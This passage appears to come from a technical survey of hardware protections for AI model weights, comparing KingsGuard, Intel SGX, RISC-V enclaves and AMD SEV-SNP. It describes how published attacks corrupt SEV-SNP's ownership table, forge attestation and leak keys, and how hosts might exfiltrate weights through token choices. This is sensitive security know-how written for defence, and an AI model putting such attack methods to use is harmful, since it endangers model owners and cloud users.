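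The evidence for the rest is a written argument. The team sorts the twelve published attacks into four classes, represents each class with a few instructions, and explains which check would stop them. The reasoning about SGXDump and leaks through a shared peripheral connection seems sound for those instruction sequences. But a real attacker would adapt to the defence, for instance by corrupting a pointer instead of a return address, and neither test included an adapted attack.

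### Hardware and speed

The processor on the FPGA is small and executes instructions in order. FPGA designers measure size in lookup tables (LUTs), which implement the logic, and registers, which hold one bit each.

| Component | Extra LUTs | Extra registers |
|---|---|---|
| Basic enclave support, including the Ownership Table | 985 | 837 |
| Data tracking | 1,812 | 293 |
| Authorised release | 2,356 | 4,491 |
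| Total | 5,153 (10.8%) | 5,621 (12.9%) |

Most of the hardware added for authorised release is the circuit that computes the hashes. That circuit would take up a much smaller share of a server processor, so the percentages are a poor guide to the overhead there. The additions raised power consumption by 0.9% and didn't lower the maximum clock speed.

To measure the effect on speed, the team ran two collections of small programs for embedded devices, Embench and MiBench, entirely inside an enclave. The table shows how much each feature slowed them down, along with the transformer program:

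| Feature | Embench | MiBench | Transformer program |
|---|---|---|---|
| Basic enclave support | 0.46% | About 5% | 3.1% |
| Data tracking | 2.33% | 2.8% | 2.25% |
| Authorised release | 0.09% | 0.5% | 0.2% |
| Sum | 2.88% | About 8.3% | 5.55% |

Allaqband and colleagues report a headline average slowdown of 5.69% but don't explain how they calculated it. The midpoint of the two collections' slowdowns is 5.59%, so 5.69% may be the average of the unrounded figures. A cache that resists timing attacks added a further 1.93% on average.

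Data tracking slows a program more when it uses memory heavily, because every load also fetches a mark, and the marks take up space in the processor's caches that ordinary data could use. The slowdown for one MiBench hashing program fell from 6.1% to 2.3% as the team enlarged the caches. The Embench program with the most memory accesses, mont64, slowed down much more than the others.

Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues (2025) note in *Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* that memory bandwidth limits how fast a language model generates tokens. BliMe gives some idea of how large the slowdown could be, since ElAtali and colleagues tested it on larger programs and a more complex processor. It ran 23% slower when each request for marks was as big as the request for data. In simulation, shrinking the requests for marks to an eighth of that size reduced the slowdown from 25%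 to 8%.

KingsGuard's marks are more compact. One 64-byte cache line holds the marks for a whole page, so a program that reads weights in order would fetch one extra line for every 64 lines of data. This might use little extra bandwidth, but nobody has measured it for a language model.

### From a small board to a server

The marks need eight times as much memory as the Ownership Table. On a server with 2 TiB of memory, the table would fill 4 GiB and the marks, at one bit for every 64 bits of memory, would fill 32 GiB. Together they would take up about 1.8% of the server's memory, which is acceptable. The prototype already keeps the marks in ordinary memory. If the developer marked whole pages instead of single words, the marks would shrink to 64 MiB. Marking whole pages might suit weights, since all of them are sensitive.

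It is less clear where the prototype stored the table, because its 837 extra registers could hold only 13 entries. The team's board has 256 MB of memory, according to Digilent's *Arty A7 Reference Manual*, so a full table would cover 65,536 pages and take up 512 KiB, or about 4.2 million bits. The FPGA has roughly 127,000 one-bit registers in total, too few to hold a full table. The table could have fitted in the chip's separate memory blocks, but it would have used 84% of the space, leaving the rest for the caches. The paper doesn't say whether the team did this, kept the table in the board's main memory, or covered only a few pages.

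Where the table is stored affects the speed measurements. A lookup inside the chip takes very little time, but a 4 GiB table would have to be in main memory, where each lookup is slow unless the processor caches the result. The 0.46% and 5% figures for basic enclave support may therefore leave out a slowdown that would occur on a server.

### Releasing a model's answers

Every answer depends on the weights, so a version of KingsGuard that tracked them properly would mark all of the model's output. The developer would then have to approve a route for each legitimate answer. An inference program has a great many of these routes, while a transformer monitor may have only a handful.

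*Efficient Control Flow Attestation by Speculating on Control Flow Path Representations* (2025) explains that the number of possible routes grows exponentially with the size of a program, a problem known as path explosion. Thirty independent yes-or-no branches give more than a billion routes, and storing a 32-byte hash for each would take 32 GiB. The syringe pump program had only about 13,000 instructions, yet Abera and colleagues called exploring all paths in a general program an open problem. KingsGuard also resets its hash only when the enclave exits, so if a server stayed inside the enclave between prompts, the hash for the next answer would include the history of earlier ones.

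Other designs avoid listing every route, but they have drawbacks. *HPCCFA* (Pott, Wilke and colleagues, 2026) presents a checker for Keystone, a RISC-V enclave system. The checker compares the processor's counts of events, such as completed instructions, with counts that a valid route could produce. It withholds the enclave's output until this check succeeds, and by design it never rejects a valid route. It detected violations well in short, simple stretches of code but missed many in long, complex ones. A developer could shorten the stretches by adding measurement points, but this slows the program.

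A more practical KingsGuard design would put a small, simple release program, with few routes to approve, in its own enclave. The inference program would send its answers there for encryption. However, KingsGuard has no private way for two enclaves to share memory, so the answers would need protection in transit, and the inference program's enclave would need an approved route to send them.

Even with a perfect list of routes, the developer would learn only that an answer took the right one, because the hash does not limit how much the answer reveals. Rinberg and colleagues study an attacker who controls the server that runs the model and hides pieces of the weights in ordinary-looking answers by choosing among several plausible next tokens. If a service sends out about 1 TB a day, the attacker could extract a 1 TB model in roughly a day. Their defence replays prompts on a separate trusted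 server, using the same random seed, and checks whether the tokens match. In their tests on a model with 30 billion parameters, this cut the information that could leak without detection to less than 0.5%, so the theft would take more than 200 days.

Detection can still miss the theft of small secrets. *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration* (Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr, 2026) improved detection by combining weak evidence from many answers. When the attacker didn't know the random seed, the method raised the alarm after a median of 6 to 14 answers, depending on the model. An attacker who knew the seed was harder to detect, and on one model could leak about 0.03 bits per token for all 250 answers in the test without raising the alarm. At that rate, stealing a 1 TB model would take hundreds of trillions of tokens, but stealing a 256-bit encryption key would take only about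 8,400.

KingsGuard would make this attack harder to start, because the attacker would first have to control how the program picks its tokens. If the attacker did so by changing data but not the path, KingsGuard would release the answers as usual. A developer would want to limit the volume of output and replay some answers in addition to checking the path.

Each mark is also a single bit, which can show that some text is sensitive but not whose it is. A server often processes several users' prompts at once, and if a bug put one user's text into another user's answer, the approved route would release it. BliMe's marks can identify the client that supplied the data, and its hardware encrypts each result with that client's key, so such a mix-up would reveal nothing. But BliMe also faults when an instruction combines data from two owners. If the developer's weights and the user's prompt had different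 marks, the program would fault the first time it multiplied them.

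## Intel SGX and the RISC-V monitors

Intel's Software Guard Extensions (SGX) brought enclaves to commercial processors about a decade before KingsGuard. An SGX enclave is a protected part of an ordinary application. Allaqband and colleagues borrowed this model for KingsGuard, but SGX records more about each page. SGX can also measure the whole program before it runs, whereas KingsGuard checks only its two signed sections.

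### What SGX records about each page

SGX sets aside a block of the machine's memory for enclaves, called the Enclave Page Cache. The processor keeps all other software out of this block and rejects requests from devices, a problem that KingsGuard leaves to the platform. A separate table, the Enclave Page Cache Map, has one entry for each page in the block. The entry for a page of weights might look like this:

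| Field | What it records | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Valid | Whether the page is in use | Yes |
| Type | Ordinary code and data, or one of SGX's own control structures | Ordinary |
| Owner | The control page of the enclave that owns this page | Enclave 7's control page |
| Address | The virtual address at which the page must appear | The address where the program expects its weights |
| Permissions | Whether the enclave may read, write or execute the page | Read only |

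Only SGX instructions can change the map of page owners. The operating system uses these instructions to assign pages, and an assignment fails if the page already has an owner.

The operating system also writes the page tables, as it does for any program. When the processor looks up an enclave's address in them, it checks the result against the map. The running enclave must own the page, the page must appear at its recorded address, and the access must fit the recorded permissions. The processor then caches the approved translation in the translation lookaside buffer (TLB) and doesn't repeat the check until it has to look up the address again. It empties the TLB when a core enters or leaves an enclave, so the operating system can't leave a false translation there.

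The address field stops the page swap that KingsGuard's table allows. If the host exchanges two pages that both belong to enclave 7, the owner is still correct but the addresses are wrong, and the processor raises a fault. SGX also stops the host from redirecting the enclave's private addresses to unprotected memory. Each enclave declares a range of virtual addresses when it starts, and the processor requires every address in that range to map to a page in the protected block.

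The map doesn't hide which pages an enclave uses. The operating system controls the page tables, so it can make pages temporarily unavailable and watch for the resulting faults. These faults could expose users' prompts, as they could in KingsGuard. SGX also encrypts enclave memory, but on some machines that protection has since been defeated by interposers, devices placed between the processor and its memory modules.

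### Building and measuring an enclave

SGX measures an enclave while the operating system loads it, using four instructions:

1. ECREATE sets up the enclave's control page, records its address range and starts a hash.
2. EADD copies one 4 KiB page into the protected block and fills in its map entry. It also adds the page's position, type and permissions to the hash.
3. EEXTEND adds 256 bytes of the page's contents to the hash, so a full page takes 16 calls.
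4. EINIT ends the process. The operating system supplies a structure that the developer signed in advance, which contains the expected hash. The processor verifies the signature and compares the expected hash with the one it computed. If either check fails, the enclave can't run.

In simplified form, the result is

measurement = h(s ‖ p₁ ‖ c₁ ‖ p₂ ‖ c₂ ‖ …)

where s is the enclave's declared size, p₁ is the position, type and permissions of the first page, and c₁ is its contents. After EINIT, the processor rejects further calls to EADD and EEXTEND for that enclave.

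Suppose a dishonest host changes one instruction in page 1,444, which holds the inference program's code. In KingsGuard, the signed marks and path hashes would stay the same, so the signature would still be valid. In SGX, c₂ would change, the measurement would no longer match the signed value, and EINIT would fail. The host can't make the change after the measurement either, because EADD has already moved the page into protected memory.

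A developer can add a page without measuring its contents, which is reasonable for empty working memory. The measurement still records that the page exists, but the host can fill it with anything before the enclave starts. The program therefore has to overwrite or check such pages before relying on them.

EINIT alone doesn't protect a remote developer, because the signed structure includes the public key that the processor uses to verify it. A provider could alter the inference program, compute a new hash and sign it with its own key, and both checks would succeed. The developer would detect the change through attestation. The processor produces a report containing the measurement and a hash of the signer's public key, and an enclave called the quoting enclave signs this information for a remote verifier. The altered program would have the wrong measurement and the wrong signer, so the developer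 would withhold the key to the weights.

The verifier also has to check the enclave's settings. SGX has a debug mode that lets outside software read and change most of an enclave's memory. The measurement doesn't cover this setting, but the report includes it. A developer who checked only the measurement could release the key to the right program running in debug mode, and the host could then read the weights.

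### Trusting a program or trusting its signer

SGX gives every enclave two identities. MRENCLAVE is a measurement that changes whenever the measured program changes. MRSIGNER is the hash of the signer's public key, so it is the same for every enclave the developer signs with that key. A verifier can base its decision on either.

The developer faces the same choice when an enclave stores data on the host's disk. The enclave encrypts, or "seals", the data with a key that the processor derives from its own secret and one of the two identities. If the key depends on MRENCLAVE, only the same program on the same processor can recover it, so the next release can't open the old files. Later releases can open them if the key depends on MRSIGNER instead.

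Signer-based keys have some protection against old releases. According to the blog post *intel sgx sealing* (2017), such a key also depends on a product number and a security version number. An enclave can obtain the key only if it has the same signer and product number, and a security version at least as high as the key's.

Suppose release 12 of the inference program has security version 4 and a bug that leaks memory. The developer fixes the bug in release 13 and raises the security version to 5. Release 13 can open files sealed by either release, but release 12 can't open files that release 13 sealed under version 5. However, the host may have kept a copy of release 12 and the weights it sealed. Release 12 still has a valid signature, so the host can start it, let it open the old file and exploit the bug. If the developer forgets to raise the security version, release 12 can open the new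 files too.

The version number therefore protects only what the developer seals after the fix. To protect the weights in the old file, the developer would have to keep the decryption key off the host's disk, send it only after attestation each time the enclave starts, and refuse to send it to release 12. The developer can refuse release 12 by removing its hash from the list of approved programs if the verifier checks exact measurements, but a verifier that checks signer identities has to require a minimum security version.

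Exact measurements take more work, since every update needs a new entry on the list. But they limit the damage if someone steals the signing key, because the thief can sign a new program but can't give it an approved hash. The extra work seems worthwhile for valuable weights.

Updates are harder still on RISC-V. Wilde and colleagues write that no RISC-V enclave design supports secure updates and migration from end to end. An enclave's stored data can usually be read only by one exact program on one processor, so to update the program, an operator has to take the data and keys out unencrypted and put them back afterwards. Their toolkit, Keyfort, adds about 750 lines of code to the security monitor so that an old enclave can transfer its data to a new one, after which the monitor rejects the older version. They built Keyfort for cars and small devices. Updating an enclave with up to 16 KB of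 data interrupted it for 10 milliseconds, but a model's weights are millions of times larger.

### Three RISC-V designs

SGX carries out its checks in undocumented microcode that only Intel can change. RISC-V researchers have put the equivalent logic into security monitors that others can read and modify. Sanctorum is the monitor for MIT's Sanctum processor. *Keystone* (Lee, Kohlbrenner et al., 2019) describes a system that runs on unmodified RISC-V chips. *CURE* (Bahmani, Brasser et al., 2020) adds identifiers that travel through the hardware with each memory request.

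| | Sanctum with Sanctorum | Keystone | CURE |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unit of memory ownership | Fixed regions of 32 MB | Address ranges of any size | Address ranges of any size |
| Who controls the page tables | The enclave, while the hardware and monitor confine them to its own regions | The monitor checks the initial tables once, then the enclave manages them | The tables are in enclave memory; enclaves with their own kernel code manage them, and simpler ones rely on the operating system |
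| What the monitor measures or verifies | A hash of the enclave's private memory and settings | A hash of page contents, virtual addresses and settings | The developer's signature on the whole program and its settings file |
| What a distant party can verify | The hardware, the monitor and the enclave's hash | The hardware, the monitor and the enclave's hash | That a genuine device reports a particular signed program |

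Sanctum divides 2 GB of memory into 64 regions and gives each region its own part of the shared processor cache. This prevents one enclave from inferring another's activity by watching which cache entries disappear. Lebedev and colleagues also require the operating system to load an enclave's pages in ascending order of physical address, which ensures with little overhead that no physical page appears twice. Otherwise, the measurement could list two separate pages that were really the same physical page, and writing to one would silently change the other.

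Keystone uses a standard RISC-V feature called physical memory protection. Each core has a short list of address ranges and permissions, and the first entry that matches an address determines whether the access is allowed. The monitor uses the first entry to protect its own memory and the last to give the operating system access to whatever remains. Between them, it adds an entry for each enclave that blocks access to that enclave's memory. When an enclave starts running, the monitor allows access to the enclave's memory on the core running it and removes the permissions in the operating system's entry.

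This takes very little hardware, but Lee and colleagues note that processors had at most 16 entries at the time. Two are already in use, which leaves at most 14 for all the enclaves and the buffers through which they communicate. Each enclave also needs one continuous stretch of physical memory, which can be hard to find on a busy machine. However, the enclave handles its own page tables and page faults, so the operating system can't use them to track the enclave's memory accesses, as it can with SGX.

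In CURE, each core has a register that holds the identifier of the enclave it is running, much like KingsGuard's CurrEID. Every request on the system bus includes this identifier, and a circuit in front of main memory checks whether that enclave may use the address. Other circuits limit which memory each device can reach, so the monitor can reserve a device for one enclave.

Like KingsGuard, Bahmani and colleagues' CURE relies on a developer's signature, but CURE's signature covers the whole program and a settings file with a version number. The monitor gives the memory to the enclave, which shuts out the operating system, and only then verifies the contents. The monitor also signs the program's signature with a key unique to the device, and the enclave sends the resulting report to the developer, who supplies secrets only after checking it. KingsGuard's kind of load-time check can therefore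 work for a remote developer if it covers everything and the device reports the result.

### Reusing the name of an owner

An ownership table is reliable only if each entry continues to refer to the right enclave. While designing TEEvisor, Kariuki, Dong and colleagues found a way for this to fail (*Enabling Extended SGX Enclaves inside Confidential Virtual Machines*, 2026). TEEvisor recreates SGX in software, inside a confidential virtual machine on AMD processors. Its monitor maintains its own version of SGX's page map and uses AMD's hardware to keep the virtual machine's operating system out of the enclaves.

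SGX identifies an owner by the location of its control page. This is safe because SGX doesn't release the control page until the enclave has no other pages. TEEvisor can clone a running enclave, which SGX can't do. The parent and child share each page until one of them changes it, and that enclave then gets its own copy. A developer might use this to run several copies of an inference program with one set of weights in memory.

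Sharing breaks the assumption behind SGX's owner field. Suppose that the parent's control page is physical page 2,000 and that page 1,443 holds shared weights:

| Event | Enclaves using page 1,443 | Owner recorded by location | Owner recorded by unique identifier |
|---|---|---|---|
| The parent starts | Parent | 2,000 | 1 |
| The parent clones itself | Parent and child | 2,000 | 1 |
| The operating system destroys the parent | Child | 2,000, now a free page | 1 |
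| An unrelated enclave starts, with its control page at 2,000 | Child | 2,000, now the unrelated enclave | 1, while the new enclave is 3 |

The entry for page 1,443 hasn't changed, but it now points to the wrong enclave. The new enclave can't simply read the weights, because the monitor also controls its page tables. But a monitor that relied on the old entry could approve a management instruction for the wrong enclave, such as a request by the operating system to remove a page or change its type.

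Kariuki and colleagues fix this by giving each enclave a unique identifier, recording its parent, and counting the enclaves in each family that are still active. To request a change to a page, the operating system must name the enclave concerned, and the monitor checks the page's owner against the family record. Ordinary SGX doesn't have this problem because its enclaves can't share protected pages.

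Other designs also reuse enclave identifiers. Sanctorum identifies an enclave by the physical address of its records, and CURE's prototype has only 13 numbers for ordinary enclaves, which it recycles. Both clean up an enclave's memory before another enclave can use it. KingsGuard has no published procedure for destroying an enclave. If a server version gave a destroyed enclave's number to a new enclave while some pages still carried that number, the new enclave could read those pages directly, because the hardware compares only the numbers. KingsGuard's entries are 64 bits wide, so the monitor could avoid this by never using a number twice.

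### Large models in small enclaves

SGX enclaves suit small programs better than large models. One reason is that SGX confines enclaves to a fixed block of memory, while TEEvisor can turn any of its virtual machine's ordinary memory into enclave memory.

Measuring the weights also takes time. TEEvisor needs about 25 microseconds to add and measure each page, so loading 140 GB of weights would take more than 14 minutes, compared with about 34 seconds without measurement. A developer could instead put the expected hash of the weights in the measured program and have the program check the weights after it starts. This would still connect the weights to the attestation if the program checked them after they were in protected memory and before using them.

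Crossing the enclave's boundary adds further delay. In TEEvisor, entering an enclave takes 9.7 microseconds and leaving it takes 9.9. Programs that mostly calculate slow down only slightly, and a standard set of computing tests ran 4.8% slower on average. Memcached, a program that constantly exchanges small messages over the network, lost more than 80% of its throughput when every request to the operating system left the enclave. It ran at about its normal speed with different supporting software that avoided most of these exits. A language model running entirely on the main processor would probably perform more like the computing tests.

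The GPU is a more serious obstacle. Bahmani and colleagues explain that an enclave limited to user mode can't contain a device driver, so any data it shares with a device passes through a driver in the untrusted operating system. If the data is unencrypted, the operating system can read it. They conclude that such enclaves can't protect services that use GPUs, and recommend these enclaves for short tasks such as generating one-time passwords. CURE's larger enclaves can include the driver and have exclusive access to the device.

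Confidential virtual machines offer a similar solution on commercial hardware by letting the developer put the driver and the inference program in the same protected machine. The developer must then trust a complete operating system, which is much larger than an SGX enclave and has more places for bugs. TEEvisor reduces that trust for the programs in its enclaves but leaves the virtual machine's drivers outside them. A developer could use one of these enclaves to guard a signing key, while the weights and the GPU driver stayed in the surrounding virtual machine.

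## AMD SEV-SNP and the attacks on its ownership table

SEV-SNP (Secure Encrypted Virtualization with Secure Nested Paging) is AMD's technology for confidential virtual machines. Amazon, Microsoft and Google all offer it in their clouds. SEV-SNP relies on an ownership table, the Reverse Map Table (RMP), which has the same purpose as KingsGuard's but must cover terabytes of memory. Between October 2025 and November 2026, researchers at ETH Zurich published four attacks that defeated it. Three corrupted the table while the machine was setting it up, and the fourth turned off the ownership check for devices. None of them relied on a fault in the comparison that the hardware makes on each access.

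### Why each row needs an address

AMD introduced its ownership table in SEV-SNP, the third version of its memory encryption technology for virtual machines. The first version, SEV, encrypts each virtual machine's memory with a separate key. The second, SEV-ES, also encrypts the register values that the processor saves when a virtual machine stops running. In both of these earlier versions, the hypervisor still decides which physical page each guest address (an address that the virtual machine treats as physical) maps to. It can therefore rearrange the virtual machine's pages, even though it can't write anything meaningful into encrypted memory.

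*RMPocalypse* (Schlüter and Shinde, 2025) illustrates the problem with two functions in a victim's program. `auth` checks a user's credentials and returns 0 if they are valid, while `dummy` always returns 0.

| Function | Guest address | Physical address before the swap | Physical address the host substitutes |
|---|---|---|---|
| auth | 0x1000 | 0x8000 | 0x9000 |
| dummy | 0x2000 | 0x9000 | 0x8000 |

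After the swap, a call to auth runs dummy, and every login succeeds. Encryption doesn't prevent this, because neither page has changed or moved in physical memory and both still decrypt correctly. A table that recorded only owners wouldn't prevent it either.

Like SGX's page map, an RMP row therefore also records where its page belongs, in this case as a guest address. The row for physical address 0x9000 contains the guest address 0x2000. When the victim calls auth at 0x1000 and the hypervisor's page tables lead to 0x9000, the two guest addresses differ and the hardware refuses the access. In simplified form, virtual machine *v* can use physical page *p* at guest address *g* if

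owner[*p*] = *v* and address[*p*] = *g* and validated[*p*] = 1

The third condition deals with replacement. If the host takes away a page of weights and assigns a different physical page to the same owner at the same guest address, the first two conditions still hold. But the new page's row starts with its validated flag at 0, and the hypervisor can't set that flag. The virtual machine has to accept the page first, and it can refuse if it has already accepted one at that address.

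KingsGuard only partly protects against the swap. Its Ownership Table would allow it. The monitor intercepts page faults, but Linux can later edit an existing page-table entry without causing one.

KingsGuard's path hashes would catch some swaps. If dummy jumps differently from auth, the final hash would be wrong and the hardware would withhold any marked data, although the attacker would still have logged in. A host that swapped two pages of weights would probably leave the jumps unchanged, so the hardware would release the model's wrong answers as usual.

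Adding an address to each entry in KingsGuard's table looks like a small change. Entries are 64 bits wide, and a virtual page number takes 27 bits under RISC-V's common 39-bit addressing scheme, which would leave 37 bits for the EID. The monitor would have to record the address along with the owner, and the hardware would have to compare both.

### What a row holds and who can change it

Each RMP row takes 16 bytes and covers one 4 KiB page. A server with 4 TiB of memory has 2³⁰ pages, so its table takes 16 GiB, or 0.4% of the memory. AMD therefore keeps the table in main memory.

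Besides the owner, the address and the validated flag, each row has a flag that stops the hypervisor from changing it. AMD documents ten kinds of page, each with its own combination of these fields, and Schlüter and Shinde observed at least two undocumented kinds. Three parties can change a row, each within limits. One is the Platform Security Processor, a small Arm core that runs AMD's firmware and has more privilege than anything else on the chip.

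| Who | How | Permitted changes |
|---|---|---|
| Hypervisor | The RMPUPDATE instruction | Offer a free page to a virtual machine, freeze a page so that the security processor can work on it, take back a page that the firmware has given up |
| Virtual machine | The PVALIDATE instruction | Accept a page that the hypervisor has offered |
| Security processor | Its firmware, usually at the hypervisor's request | Load a virtual machine's first pages, move pages, give up pages that the firmware no longer needs |

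This arrangement covers several things that KingsGuard's published design leaves open. The security processor loads the virtual machine's first pages and computes the measurement from their contents and layout, so the host can't alter the initial code undetected. If the hypervisor runs short of memory and moves a page to disk, a hash of the page stays in memory that the hypervisor can't write to, so an altered or outdated copy won't match when the page returns.

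The table also applies to devices. *BREAKFAST*, by Giersfeld, Schlüter and Shinde, explains that the IOMMU, which translates and checks devices' memory requests, uses the RMP to block any request for a page that the hypervisor doesn't own.

SEV-SNP stops the hypervisor from writing to a virtual machine's pages but normally lets it read them in encrypted form. The same data at the same physical address always encrypts to the same result, so the hypervisor can see when a value changes back to an earlier one. An optional feature called ciphertext hiding blocks these reads.

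The context page that the security processor keeps for each virtual machine is especially valuable to an attacker. It holds the measurement and the owner's chosen settings, including whether to allow debugging. The security processor encrypts the page with a key that only it has, and the RMP stops the host from overwriting the page. Without the RMP's protection, a host can make one virtual machine's attestation reports describe another, or turn on debugging and have the security processor decrypt the victim's memory.

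### A table that protects itself

The ownership table sits in main memory, where the hypervisor could overwrite it if it were unprotected. AMD uses the table's own entries to prevent this. They assign the pages that hold the table to the firmware, so the hardware blocks any direct write by the hypervisor.

In a 16 GiB table, the rows that cover the table itself take up 64 MiB. The rows that cover those take up 256 KiB, and the rows that cover those take up 1 KiB, which fits in one page. That page contains a row that covers the page itself (or two such rows, depending on alignment). Schlüter and Shinde call this a single point of failure, because anyone who controls that row can use it to gain access to the rest of the table.

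None of this protection exists until something has filled in the rows. The machine therefore goes through a setup procedure before it can run any confidential virtual machine:

1. The hypervisor reserves memory for the table and asks the security processor to start.
2. The security processor checks the machine's settings, for instance whether all cores agree on which addresses lead to memory and which lead to devices.
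3. It sets up two barriers against writes to the reserved memory, one at the processor cores and one at the memory controller.
4. It writes the first rows.
5. It removes the barrier at the memory controller and turns on the normal checks.

Schlüter and Shinde found that one of the two barriers in step 3 was missing. AMD's published firmware source includes a call that should activate the barrier at the cores. But the call goes to the security processor's operating system, whose source AMD hasn't published, so reading the published code was not enough to reveal the gap. The researchers found it by experiment, ruling out other explanations such as poor coordination between caches. The cores could prepare altered rows in their caches during setup, and the alterations reached memory after the security processor removed the working barrier.

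This attack, RMPocalypse, succeeded on all three generations of AMD processor the researchers tried: Zen 3 (EPYC 7313), Zen 4 (EPYC 9124) and Zen 5 (EPYC 9135). Using one altered row, they forged attestation reports, enabled debugging on virtual machines whose owners had forbidden it, restored old register values and injected code.

The researchers told AMD about the flaw in February 2025, and AMD published it that October as CVE-2025-0033. The Hacker News (2025) reported that AMD described it as a race condition during setup and rated its severity 5.9 out of 10. The server maker Thomas-Krenn, in its *Safety instructions for AMD-SB-3020*, lists EPYC 7003, 8004, 9004 and 9005 processors as affected and directs customers to firmware updates.

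### Writes that never reach the table

The next attack interfered with the route between the security processor and memory, rather than with the barriers. AMD assembles its server processors from several smaller chips, and a network called the Infinity Fabric carries requests among the cores, memory and devices. Routing rules determine whether an address leads to memory or to a device. The security processor sets the rules for main memory, and the motherboard maker's start-up firmware (the BIOS or UEFI) sets those for devices. AMD's threat model treats this firmware as untrusted, and a host can replace it.

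*FABRICKED* (Schlüter, Wech and Shinde, USENIX Security 2026) found that a malicious UEFI couldn't alter the rules for main memory but could alter the rules for devices. This mattered even though SEV-SNP doesn't use device memory for anything important, because the fabric applied the device rules first, even to requests for main memory, contrary to AMD's documentation. The host could therefore divert the security processor's writes in step 4 to a device.

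The real table then kept the zeros its memory held at the start. In AMD's format, a row of zeros means the hypervisor owns the page and can read and write it. The researchers gained read and write access to the victim's memory, forged attestation reports and enabled debugging.

KingsGuard's table has the same dangerous default. If zero meant "no access" instead, a failed setup would probably leave the machine unable to run anything. A host can already do that by switching the machine off, so the attacker would gain nothing.

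AMD's *SEV-SNP Routing Misconfiguration* (2026) attributes the flaw, CVE-2025-54510, to security processor firmware that failed to verify a lock on the routing settings. AMD's description mentions only "some Zen 5-based products", but its list of fixes also covers Zen 3 and Zen 4 processors.

AMD again rated the severity at 5.9, which is misleading for a model developer. The score includes a loss of integrity but not of confidentiality, although the researchers could read the victim's memory. It is also lower because the attacker needs administrative privileges, which a cloud provider always has. A developer who ranked updates by severity could install this one too late.

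*Mior*, presented at CCS 2026, describes an attack that sends the security processor's reads and writes to a device the host controls, so reading each value back does not reveal lost writes. According to The Hacker News' *New Mior and Skyfall Attacks Let Rogue Cloud Hosts Steal Secrets* (2026), the researchers used a graphics card because they believe the security processor checks its own writes, and the card could return the expected values. Setup finished without errors, but part of the real table remained empty, including the row that protects the table itself.

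In one test, the team enabled debugging on a virtual machine that had it disabled, then read and wrote its memory. In another, they copied the measurement of a harmless virtual machine into a malicious one. This second attack defeats key release, because the developer would receive a correctly signed report with the measurement of the approved inference program and send the key to the attacker's program. The tests succeeded with ciphertext hiding turned on, and the debugging attack worked in all 1,000 attempts.

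Mior requires control of the hypervisor and the BIOS, plus a suitable device. A provider that rents out AI servers has all three. The team tested only the EPYC 9135. It considers Zen 3 and Zen 4 chips potentially affected but couldn't test them because it had no setup that let it change their BIOS. The team describes Mior as separate from Fabricked, so the fix for Fabricked doesn't protect against it. AMD dated its firmware for the security processor 12 August 2026 and planned to send server makers the accompanying platform firmware in December.

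### Misusing the security processor's privileges

BreakFAST, published at the IEEE Symposium on Security and Privacy in 2026, doesn't depend on setup. The security processor performs some operations at the hypervisor's request, such as moving a virtual machine's page to a different physical location. Giersfeld and colleagues found that the processor performs these operations with the highest privilege on the chip, even when the task doesn't need it.

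The host can also choose the addresses of some small components on the chip and make them overlap with main memory. The security processor checks that an address is a legitimate memory address and writes to it, but the fabric delivers the write to the component. This is a confused deputy attack, in which someone with few privileges tricks a more privileged party into acting for them.

The team used these writes to turn off the IOMMU's SEV-SNP protection. Even if every row of the RMP was correct, the IOMMU no longer enforced it, so devices under the host's control could read and write the victim's memory. The researchers then forged attestation reports and enabled debugging on Zen 4 and Zen 5 processors. The attack took between 1 and 25 milliseconds, always succeeded and required no knowledge of the victim.

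The problem was reported in September 2025. AMD (2026) divides it into two vulnerabilities, with severity scores of 5.9 and 8.5, and warns that the more severe one could let an attacker run code on the security processor. The less severe one also affects Zen 3. AMD sent fixes for the main EPYC processors to server makers between late November and mid-December 2025.

*Overview of Interconnect Corruption Attacks (XCA)* traces Fabricked and BreakFAST to a common cause. AMD designed the Infinity Fabric for machines whose owners trust the BIOS and the hypervisor to configure it. SEV-SNP treats both as untrusted but left them able to change much of the configuration. The overview argues that the settings span dozens of components and interact in too many ways to test exhaustively, so interconnects need a new design.

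Later findings support that argument. Mior appeared after AMD had fixed Fabricked. AMD's *ASP non-Coherent Memory Access* describes another attack, Staleus, in which a setting the hypervisor controls makes the security processor copy outdated data from memory, so a virtual machine loses its latest changes. The attack affects Zen 4 and Zen 5 servers but needs precise timing. In February, AMD (2026) also disclosed a minor flaw involving missing checks around the table's setup.

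Intel configures its interconnect differently, using signed software that it supplies for each motherboard. Schlüter and colleagues also wanted to study Intel's checks but gave up because the mechanism is proprietary and undocumented. The lack of a published attack of this kind on Intel is therefore weak evidence that its design is safer.

### A leak that leaves the table intact

SKYFALL, which researchers from ETH Zurich and Google published in November 2026, reads data left behind in the processor's cache, the small, fast memory that holds recently used values. It works even if every row of the ownership table is correct and the hardware enforces it.

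AMD's processors save time by using a short hash of a value's address to predict where it is in the cache. Different addresses can have the same hash, so the prediction can be wrong. The processor later checks the full address and discards a wrong guess, but by then it may have started computing with somebody else's data, and the timing of later instructions can reveal what that data was. AMD had issued defences against an earlier group of these leaks, called Transient Scheduler Attacks. *SKYFALL* shows that the hashes also cover physical addresses and addresses internal to the processor, and that those defences had gaps.

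In the attack on SEV-SNP, the hypervisor makes a virtual machine fail to start. By then the processor has already loaded part of the machine's saved register values into the cache, and it skips the usual clean-up. The researchers used this to recover register values and a disk-encryption key. To make the key easier to recover, they changed the test machine's kernel so that it paused while the key was in the registers. According to The Hacker News, they argue that a real attacker could catch the key there with SEV-Step, an existing technique for advancing a virtual machine in tiny steps.

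A leak this slow would be a poor way to copy 140 GB of weights, but the key that decrypts them may be only 32 bytes long, and the inference program has to load it into registers to use it. The encrypted weights are usually on the provider's disk already, so a host that recovered the key could decrypt its own copy while the attestation report remained accurate.

AMD assigned the flaw the identifier CVE-2026-40671. The microcode (the processor's internal control code) that fixes the flaw is dated 12 August 2026, and AMD planned to give server makers the platform firmware in November.

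### What a patch level can prove

AMD responds to these attacks with patches and, for many flaws, publishes the lowest firmware or microcode version that contains the fix. An attestation report includes the versions of the security processor's firmware components and of the microcode, so a developer can withhold the key to the weights from any machine that reports an older version.

This defence should still help even though the attacks forge attestation reports. The forgeries described above change the virtual machine's measurement or settings, but the security processor adds the version numbers itself. AMD also derives each chip's signing key partly from those numbers, so old firmware can't sign a report as if it were new. A vulnerable machine can therefore misreport which program it is running, but its report should still show that its firmware is out of date.

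The check is easy to get wrong, because the relevant number depends on both the flaw and the processor. These are the minimum values that AMD listed in April 2026 for Fabricked and in May 2026 for BreakFAST, converted to ordinary decimal numbers:

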